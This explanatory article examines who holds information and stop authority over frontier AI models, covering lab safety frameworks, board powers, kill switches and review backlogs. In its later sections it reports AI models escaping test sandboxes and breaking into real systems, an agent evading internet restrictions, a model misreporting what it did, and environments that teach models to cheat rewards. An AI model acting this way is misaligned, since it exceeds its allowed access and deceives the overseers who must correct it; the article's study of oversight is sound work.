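# Centralised and distributed authority in AI safety governance

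## What is centralised or distributed when decisions about AI risk are made?

AI safety governance is the set of rules, offices and working habits by which people decide whether an AI system is too dangerous to build, release or keep running. Much of the argument is about who should learn of a system's dangers and who should have the power to act on them. One answer is to give this knowledge and power to a single body, such as a safety board inside a company or a government agency above it, and the opposite is to leave them with the many teams, companies and local officials who work closest to the system. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, points out that the choice comes up at every scale, from the design of an international agency to whether a company puts an ethicist on each team or gathers its auditors in one office.

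The decisions concern general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts, defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training adjusts a very large collection of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Before release, which means making the model available outside the lab, the lab runs evaluations. These test what the model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can help someone make a pathogen or whether it deceives the people supervising it. Usually the lab keeps the weights and sells access to the model as a service, which it can later switch off. Some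 developers instead publish the weights (the model then has "open weights"), and they cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives some of these terms legal definitions. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later adjustments. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Lending a model to outside testers does not count as deploying it.

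### Information, starting and stopping

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab sees a worrying test result two days before a release. In a few of several hundred runs, the model gave a tester useful help with a dangerous pathogen, which earlier models refused to do. The result may reflect a real danger or a fault in the test. Where her result goes, who may release the model and who may hold it back are separate questions, but people who argue about whether the lab should "centralise safety" tend to treat them as one. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) similarly separate the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. They observe that in frontier AI different parties hold these, with no structure connecting them.

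A lab can centralise information about risk while leaving decisions distributed. For example, it might send every worrying result to one safety office but let each product team decide whether to release or pause its own models. If an engineer reports such a result, the office might read it that afternoon and agree that it looks bad, but the product manager can still release the model because the office can only advise.

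The lab might instead let only its chief executive approve releases, let any engineer hold one, and leave test results with the team that produced them. Only the power to start a release is then centralised. An engineer can hold a release on her own judgement, without persuading anyone else. But she cannot easily find out whether other teams have seen the same odd result, and knowing this might help her tell whether the test was faulty.

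In another kind of lab, each team decides when to release and keeps its own results. Only a safety board has stop authority, meaning the power to halt training, release or operation, whether or not its holder may also start them. The board could prevent the release, but it does not know there is a reason to. Preventing it therefore depends on escalation, which means passing a concern up to someone with more authority. The engineer has two days to get her message past her manager and onto the board's agenda.

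Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt it in time to change the outcome, with some penalty if they fail to do so. An office that can only advise has no control under this definition, and neither does a board that learns of a problem too late to affect the outcome.

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) divided a decision into initiation (proposing it), ratification (approving it), implementation and monitoring. They argued that where managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their choices, the organisations that survive have different people approve and monitor decisions from those who propose and implement them. By that reasoning, a lab's product team should not approve its own release. But Fama and Jensen were concerned with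 owners' money, and a frontier model could injure people who own no share in the lab. An approver who answers only to the owners may therefore still approve releases that are too risky for everyone else.

Fama and Jensen's paper also explains why authority may be distributed. Some knowledge is "specific", meaning detailed and hard to pass on. The engineer has watched hundreds of test runs and knows which oddities usually turn out to be bugs, but could convey little of this to the board in a two-page memo. Where such knowledge is spread across an organisation, they expected the power to approve and monitor decisions to be spread out as well as the power to propose them.

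In US offshore drilling, many people can stop work but only one can allow it to resume. The federal rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, require operators to give everyone on a platform, including contractors, the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply at once. Work may resume only when one designated person, the holder of "ultimate work authority", determines that the danger does not exist or has passed. A worker who halts a job therefore gains no power to run the platform, and a mistaken stop lasts only until the designated person has looked into it. The parallel with AI is loose because the rule covers imminent danger, which a worker on a rig can often see, whereas the engineer has a puzzling number and a harm that might come months later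 or never.

Decision processes also differ in what happens if nobody acts. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that before a rocket launch, the controller asks every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A lab whose releases go ahead on schedule unless someone objects has the opposite default, so an unread report has the same effect as an approval.

### The levels at which the question arises

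A decision right is the recognised power to settle a particular question, such as whether to release a model. These rights exist at several levels, and the same arrangement can look centralised from within one level but distributed from the level above.

The smallest is a team of AI agents, which are programs built on a model that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams of one project-manager agent and eight coding agents. In one version, the coders had to take every safety concern to the manager. In another, each coder was responsible for the safety of the whole product. In a third, the manager named one coder as safety lead, with power to change any part of the code.

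Within labs, committees and executives make release decisions. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) describes Anthropic's policy as combining capability thresholds with risk reports and executive approval. Wang focuses mainly on the organisations that use the models. He argues that a hospital or bank that answers for the consequences should have the last word on a particular action by an AI system, while developers keep a strong say over whether dangerous capabilities become available at all. He is promoting his own control framework, but the distinction between the right to decide about a model and the right to decide about each use of it is useful without that framework.

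No single body in the AI industry receives the risk information and makes decisions that bind the rest, so the labs have no central authority. OpenAI can delay its own model but has no say over Google DeepMind's. Authority is distributed in the strict sense that several actors hold decision rights and none needs the others' consent.

US states have begun to collect information from the labs. California's law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the Office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The Office cannot halt a release, but the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty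 for breaches.

The engineer's result would probably not trigger an incident report. The definition covers actual harm and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but not deception in a test designed to elicit it. A large developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment results, but could wait until the day of release. Her quickest legal route might be to go to the Attorney General or a federal authority herself. The law forbids labs to retaliate against covered employees who do so with reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

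In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests frontier models, often before release and with safeguards reduced or removed. It announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Yet nobody in the federal government or at the labs has a legal duty to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and when the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of Anthropic models in June 2026, CAISI had only a marginal role in the decision. One office therefore held the test results while others decided whether to withdraw the models. The European Union has centralised further, with an AI Office under a law that applies in every member state. Schiff contrasts this with the American preference for leaving each sector to make and monitor its own rules.

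### Two opposed worries

One argument against a central body is its limited bandwidth, the amount of risk information it can take in and assess in a given time. If every team must report every oddity, the engineer's message may be one of sixty that week. Another is latency, the time between a warning sign and an effective decision about it. A board that meets only on Thursdays may decide too late to stop a release on Wednesday. A body that everyone must obey is also a target for capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, or some other narrow group, instead of its mandate. If there is only one overseer, there may be nobody left to notice. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that CAISI's staff now report to the White House and that the center has stopped publishing its research. These changes do not prove capture,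 but they make it harder to rule out.

Leaving everyone free to decide has a different danger. Suppose the engineer's lab is willing to wait three months to investigate, but expects a rival to release a similar model in the meantime. The rival is also willing to wait, but expects the same of the engineer's lab, so both go ahead. Each decision is defensible given the other, but neither lab wanted the combined result and no one can stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the frontier labs are already in this situation, each moving faster than any of them considers wise. This is a systemic risk, which arises from how the parts of a system interact even when each part works as intended. Improving one lab's judgement will not remove the risk, because poor judgement did not cause it.

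Both worries matter more when the evidence is unclear, because a board, an engineer and a rival are then more likely to reach different conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. When a result is ambiguous, the outcome can depend on who holds the decision right.

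*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* compares the history of other international regimes and lists efficiency and political power as advantages of a central institution, and slowness and brittleness as disadvantages. It warns that locking in an inadequate central structure could be worse than fragmentation. Schiff adds that local bodies may adapt sooner to local needs, while a central body with enough capacity may push through more thorough reforms.

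### Anyone may act, or anyone may block

"Distributed authority" is ambiguous unless one specifies what the authority is for. Authority over a model's release is distributed if each of five people can release it alone, and also if each can block the release alone. In the first case the model is released as soon as one person favours it, and in the second only when nobody objects.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed both rules. They assumed that everyone wants the common good and that each person's estimate of an action's value contains some honest error. If anyone may act, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action is taken, so the group does too many harmful things, which they call the unilateralist's curse. The group forgoes too many good things when anyone may block, because the most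 pessimistic estimate then decides. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The two cases are mathematically the same with the sign reversed, but the two errors are not therefore equally serious, since a lab can later release a model it held back needlessly but cannot recall published weights.

A range of voting thresholds lies between the extremes. The threshold is the number of reviewers on a panel who must agree before a release or a stop takes effect. If a release needs *k* approvals from *n* reviewers, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to block it. On a panel of five, it takes five refusals to block a release that needs one approval, three if it needs three approvals, and one if it needs all five. Raising the number of approvals needed for a release therefore lowers the number of refusals needed to block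 it. Once the model is running, a lab can choose one threshold for switching it off and another for switching it back on, as the offshore rules do with work on a platform.

Different rules can also apply at different levels. The engineer's lab may let any reviewer block a release, and she may use that power well. But in the wider industry anyone may still act, so a competitor whose tests missed the problem, or whose managers interpreted the same result more optimistically, can release an equivalent model a few weeks later. If that competitor publishes the weights, neither lab can halt the copies that other people run.

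## Who can halt a model inside a frontier lab?

Frontier labs publish policies on how they would deal with a dangerous model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share. The labs differ in who decides whether such a condition is met and who can overrule that decision.

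### From a test result to a decision

Suppose the engineer with the worrying pathogen result works at OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, staff run automated tests on a model before deployment and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The report also covers anything odd that affects how to read the scores, so her handful of strange runs belongs in it. A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers how the model could cause severe harm, what protections exist and how much risk remains. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that can ask for deeper tests and recommends for or against deployment. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may accept the remaining risk.

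The advisory group has little independence. Executives appoint its chair and members, who serve one-year terms. They can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster". The group therefore cannot hold up a launch, whether because it is overloaded or because it is worried. But it does make the final decision on whether the framework covers a borderline model. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that the group also settles disagreements about whether to publish a safety incident (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

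The same chain can hold back training as well as a release. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. In it, the company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it refers readers to the older framework for details of how it governs deployment. Under that framework, the chief executive accepts or rejects the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a safety review before a model passes from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The advisory group "may" take part in these decisions.

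There is also a dispute about who assesses the most serious risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The advisory group depends on reports that other people compile, so if those people dismiss the engineer's result as a fault in the test, the group may never discuss it. Like other employees, she can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with exceptions for very sensitive information. She can also report a suspected breach of the framework, which OpenAI undertakes to investigate, but neither step holds the release in the meantime.

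Anthropic has changed its chain of authority several times. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 included a commitment to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, which has since been dropped. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the officer's post. Staff sent a report on the model's capabilities to the officer and the chief executive, who decided together whether to proceed and had to inform the board before deployment.

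The third version of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all of the company's deployed models. Approval still rests with executives, as Wang noted. In its record of later changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that it can pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it, which leaves the choice to executives. The company has also widened the channels through which staff can report breaches, and staff who are unsure whether something is a breach can now ask informally.

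Google DeepMind and Meta have published less about individual decision-makers. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "alert thresholds", test results that suggest a model is nearing a dangerous capability. When a model reaches one, staff draw up a response plan, which may pause deployment or further development. Corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, review and approve the plan. The council has more power than OpenAI's advisory group because it approves plans, though its members are still company insiders.

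Under Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, research and product teams review a model's remaining risk, with a wider panel of reviewers where needed. A leadership team then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the model. Meta commits to stop developing a model if its risk is "critical" and not to release it if its risk is "high", but the executives who would bear the commercial cost of stopping also oversee the risk classification.

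| Lab | Who assesses the risk | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Powers of staff lower down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, in Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board | Can stop a research run; can report breaches |
| Anthropic | Staff, in Risk Reports | Internal and outside reviewers | Executives | Board, with a majority elected by a trust | Can report breaches |
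| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff, who also draft a response plan | Internal and outside experts | Corporate councils | Alphabet's management and board | No stop authority set out in the framework |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams | Wider panel where needed | Leadership team | Chief executive and board | No stop authority set out in the framework |

### Powers above the chief executive

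OpenAI's board may reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions and can demand reports from executives. In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay a launch, according to the news report *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it.

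The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can halt a model but cannot launch one. It relies largely on information from the executives whose decisions it reviews, so the engineer's result might not reach it in time.

Anthropic's outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post that quotes the company, describes the trust as an independent body whose trustees have experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic designed it to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly.

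The trustees cannot use any of these powers to hold a release themselves. If they thought a model too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. The trust is therefore better suited to correcting a company that has been careless for a year than to stopping a launch that is days away.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public described a second centre of power. Fortune reported that the seven co-founders hold, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's choice of directors. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

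The structure protects Anthropic from outside shareholders who might punish it for an expensive pause. It gives much less protection against a mistake by the founders, since the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of them. Directors elected by the trust could still overrule Amodei, but the founders win almost every other vote in the company. Founders also dominate the other two labs' parent companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, holds a majority of the votes there, and Meta has no equivalent of the trust to elect directors he opposes.

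### The board that dismissed its chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power when four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with them. Altman's allies pressed for his return over the weekend. On Monday Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the company announced an agreement for Altman to return, under which three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

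The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but they lacked practical authority because too few of the people whose cooperation they needed would accept the decision. Employees had money at stake as well as loyalties, because many expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The board could not run an AI lab without researchers or computing power, and Microsoft was offering Altman both.

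The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, found in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted it. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. A board that only delayed a release would be asking much less of the staff than one that dismissed the chief executive, and might well succeed. But if the chief executive refused to comply, the directors would again have to threaten dismissal, which had already failed once.

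The directors also had trouble finding out what was happening. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) that a superior who knows much less than a subordinate will often approve whatever the subordinate proposes. If Toner's account is right, OpenAI's board could have been in that position long before it tried to dismiss Altman.

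### Two decisions in September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models, and it separately held back the release of one called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI based the two decisions on different evidence and reached them at very different speeds, though the host of WBOI's radio interview with Toner, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, treated them as one.

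In July, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed the model's development, as its framework required, and voluntarily told the White House. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model, on 1 September. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some advanced training over similar worries.

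OpenAI also changed who could stop a training run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a new rule for alarms. If software detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default is therefore to stop the run if the teams are unsure or don't respond, whereas a scheduled release goes ahead by default.

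A real breach came on 20 September, when an agent working on a search exercise found a gap in its internet restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not stop for another two and a half hours. If the alarm was of the most serious kind, the August rule called for a pause about two hours sooner. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported in its headline that the kill switch had failed, so for some of the delay the teams may have been willing to stop the run but unable to.

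The wider pause began the same day and lasted until 1 October, while OpenAI investigated and added two independent layers of blocking. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that it was the company's second pause in three months. Neither 日本時事新聞's timeline nor Beaumont's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, identifies a person or committee as the decision-maker. The Preparedness Framework gives final decisions to the chief executive or a designee, but that does not establish who made this one.

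OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, became public on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which measure how well it follows what people want. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), which summarises the Journal's report, says the model was also more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and having it persist when a task becomes difficult. Beaumont quotes a statement in which she said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

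According to Beaumont, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. This is the best public example of a frontier lab holding back a model because of warnings from its staff, but it comes from the lab's own account. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the whole industry was under pressure over runaway agents. OpenAI might have been less likely to act on the same warning in a quieter month. Toner thought OpenAI was right to be cautious, but said that the labs are improvising and that each weighs conflicting evidence a little differently.

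### A central switch that many can use

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November for stopping research jobs. Each job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. A researcher or a monitoring system can withdraw that permission through Control Room. The job's own code may keep running, but within 35 seconds it can get no further output from the model.

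OpenAI built the switch into the software that runs the models because researchers constantly write and change their own code, where a safety feature could easily be lost. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that all requests fail if Control Room itself breaks down. Raj adds that a job involving agents must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that it is safe enough to run. The system is therefore centralised, but individual researchers and even software have the authority to use it.

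Restarting can be harder than stopping. After the July breach, OpenAI kept research jobs blocked until they met new security requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying of the block that "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

Control Room would have helped in September if a broken switch caused the delay, but much less if people spent those hours deciding, since the 35 seconds begin only once a person or program gives the order. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used the system or how many stops were false alarms, so it is hard to tell whether researchers feel free to stop a colleague's expensive run. The system also gives them no say over a release. The engineer could halt the job that produced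 her result, but the launch two days later would still be the chief executive's decision.

### A safety lead's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*.

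Robinson's essay is a complaint about OpenAI's culture. In passages quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, Robinson says the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, and attributes this to "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. According to NDTV Profit, the essay also criticises OpenAI for relying on releasing systems, finding their faults and then strengthening the safeguards, because this method accepts some failures in advance.

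Robinson does not allege in these passages that anyone hid or delayed a warning to the executives. Executives who expect to fix whatever goes wrong may read an accurate account of a danger and still approve the launch. In that case, getting warnings to the chief executive faster would do little good. A committee with the power to block the launch might help, provided its members did not share the executives' optimism.

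OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also pointed to wider work with outside evaluators, whose access still depends on the company, and to monitoring that catches bad behaviour earlier in training. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra supports this reply, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own tests. The training pauses fit Robinson's account better, because each followed a breach.

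Robinson called for AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields, and for new science to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. These changes might improve the information the chief executive gets before a launch, but they would not give anyone else at OpenAI the power to stop it.

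## How much risk information can a central authority handle, and how fast?

A board that can block a launch has to understand a warning before it can act on it. Suppose the engineer's lab creates such a board, the teams honestly report what they find, and the members want only to judge it correctly. The board can still be too slow, because it can take in only so much information at a time.

### Sharing out the reading

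Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He measured an organisation's efficiency by the number of managers it uses and the delay between receiving information and carrying out a decision. In the simplest version, all the information arrives at once, and the managers must combine it into a single answer. They work in parallel, and at each step a manager can add either one item or a colleague's total to their own running total.

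If *P* managers have to combine *N* items, the shortest possible delay, in steps, is

⌊*N*/*P*⌋ + ⌈log₂(*P* + *r*)⌉

where *r* is the remainder when *N* is divided by *P*. The first pair of brackets means rounding down and the second means rounding up. Take 40 reports. One manager needs 40 steps. Eight managers take five reports each and finish them in five steps, which leaves eight totals. Merging these in pairs gives four totals, then two, then one, so the whole job takes eight steps.

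Eight times the staff makes the work five times faster, but further hiring achieves very little. Twelve managers need seven steps, and no number of managers can do it in six, because merging the totals takes time however many there are. The time needed grows slowly with the number of reports, though, and with enough managers, 400 reports take only ten steps. Real warnings also keep arriving, and *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* notes that in models with repeated tasks, extra managers also let an organisation handle a faster flow of them.

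*The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) gives a reason for reports to end up in one place. In its model, people get quicker at handling a kind of information they see often, which favours specialists, but every report passed between specialists takes time to read. Because it is wasteful for two people to read the same report, each person in an efficient network reports to at most one other, and all the information reaches someone at the centre. The result assumes that the organisation needs to combine the information. A lab does need to if it wants to know whether five teams have encountered the same flaw, but one team can often establish on its own that its test was broken.

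Radner's managers also do an easy kind of work, which economists call associative computation. The answer is the same however the items are grouped. Counting incidents and finding the worst score both work this way, but deciding whether two odd results have a common cause does not. If one reviewer reads the engineer's report and another reads a similar one from a different team, each may reasonably blame a faulty test. Merging their conclusions gives "two probable faults". Someone would have to read both reports in detail to notice that the same wording set off the dangerous answers.

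### How a backlog builds up

In practice reports arrive irregularly, and some take much longer to assess than others. The simplest mathematical model of a queue allows for both. It has one desk and random arrivals, and the average time from a report's arrival to its clearance is 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both rates measured per day. For a desk that can clear 10 reports a day:

| Reports arriving per day | Average time to clear a report | Average number in the office |
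|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

Arrivals rise by less than a quarter from the first row to the last, but the delay grows twentyfold. The desk cannot use a quiet morning to work ahead on reports that have not arrived, and when it is nearly full it has little spare time to recover from a busy one. At 11 reports a day, the backlog grows by about one report every day and never clears. The office may have little warning of this. It looks comfortable at eight reports a day, but at 9.5 the engineer's result would take two days on average, which is all the time she has before the launch.

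Reviewers in a real office would respond to a growing backlog by working late or skimming. Skimming shortens the queue but makes each assessment worse, so the delay may look acceptable while the office misses more risks.

The same model gives an argument for centralising. Suppose two product teams each have a desk like this one, and each desk receives 9.5 reports a day. A report takes two days on average. If the two reviewers share a single queue, the average falls to about one day, because neither is idle while reports wait for the other. An overloaded central office therefore needs proper staffing, and only sometimes needs to be broken up.

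Sorting reports by seriousness also helps. If one report a day is serious and the desk interrupts its other work to deal with it, serious reports take about a ninth of a day on average, even when the total is 9.9 reports a day. But someone has to recognise the serious reports when they arrive. The engineer's result looks like a fault in a test, so a sensible sorter would put it at the bottom.

The frontier lab Anthropic ran into a backlog of this kind in 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company checks its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards. A badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. Automated reviews flagged suspect tasks for people to rule on. By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and in April it froze all changes for roughly a month while staff rebuilt the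 system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after someone had fixed them.

Anthropic could clear its backlog because it controlled both the production and the checking of environments, so it could pause production until the checking caught up. A government office that receives reports from five companies cannot do this unless the law lets it delay their releases. The freeze did not solve every problem. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long.

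### What a summary leaves out

Nobody at the top can read everything, so people lower down must select and condense. They may slant what they pass on in their own interest, but even careful summaries lose information, as a series of accidents in 2026 showed.

Models from four labs broke into real organisations' computers during tests run by Irregular, a security company they all used. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them.

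Irregular was well placed to notice the break-ins because it ran the tests for all four labs, but it lacked the capacity to assess the information it had centralised. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why it missed them. Labs usually wanted results within 48 to 72 hours. The break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Models are meant to hack in these tests, so ordinary security software flags most of their intended behaviour. Even a monitor that caught every real break-in and wrongly flagged only 1% of other runs would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one.

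Anthropic's search had to trade speed against coverage. It first went through 141,006 test runs using AI agents and found three incidents. This search missed a batch of records, in which Anthropic later found a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, far too many to read closely. A first pass looked only for signs of internet access and kept 9.2 million records, about 2%, which Claude, the company's model, then reviewed. Claude found no further case as serious. Because the first pass discarded 98% of the records, the method works only if that pass looks for the right signs.

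The first account of the incidents was also wrong in an important respect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published six days after the discovery, judged them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment. The models had been told they were offline, and they usually treated the internet as part of the exercise in their written reasoning. Anthropic later reran one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its run, editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real did little to change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The company concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the earlier analysis.

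A regulator who had read only the July account might have ordered better-sealed test environments without requiring changes to the model's training. The full record already contained the facts needed for the second reading, but identifying them took weeks of experiments.

Outside reviewers can learn more about a company's safeguards when they see evidence withheld from the public. One section of Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. For its October 2026 review of that section, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic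 Versus Anthropic*, summed up the review as questioning the method while affirming the conclusion.

However, METR could not see everything that mattered, and it was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement is weak evidence that the models are safe. The review appeared on 20 October, about three months after the date the risk estimate applied to. METR also used non-public material in an earlier review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered a report Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low.

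Readers of outside reviews of AI companies depend on a summary of the evidence. In November METR published a study of the pace of Anthropic's research, based on internal data and staff interviews, but Anthropic redacted much of it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. A government body with a right to the unredacted version would avoid that problem if it had staff with time to read it.

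### Public evaluators and reporting deadlines

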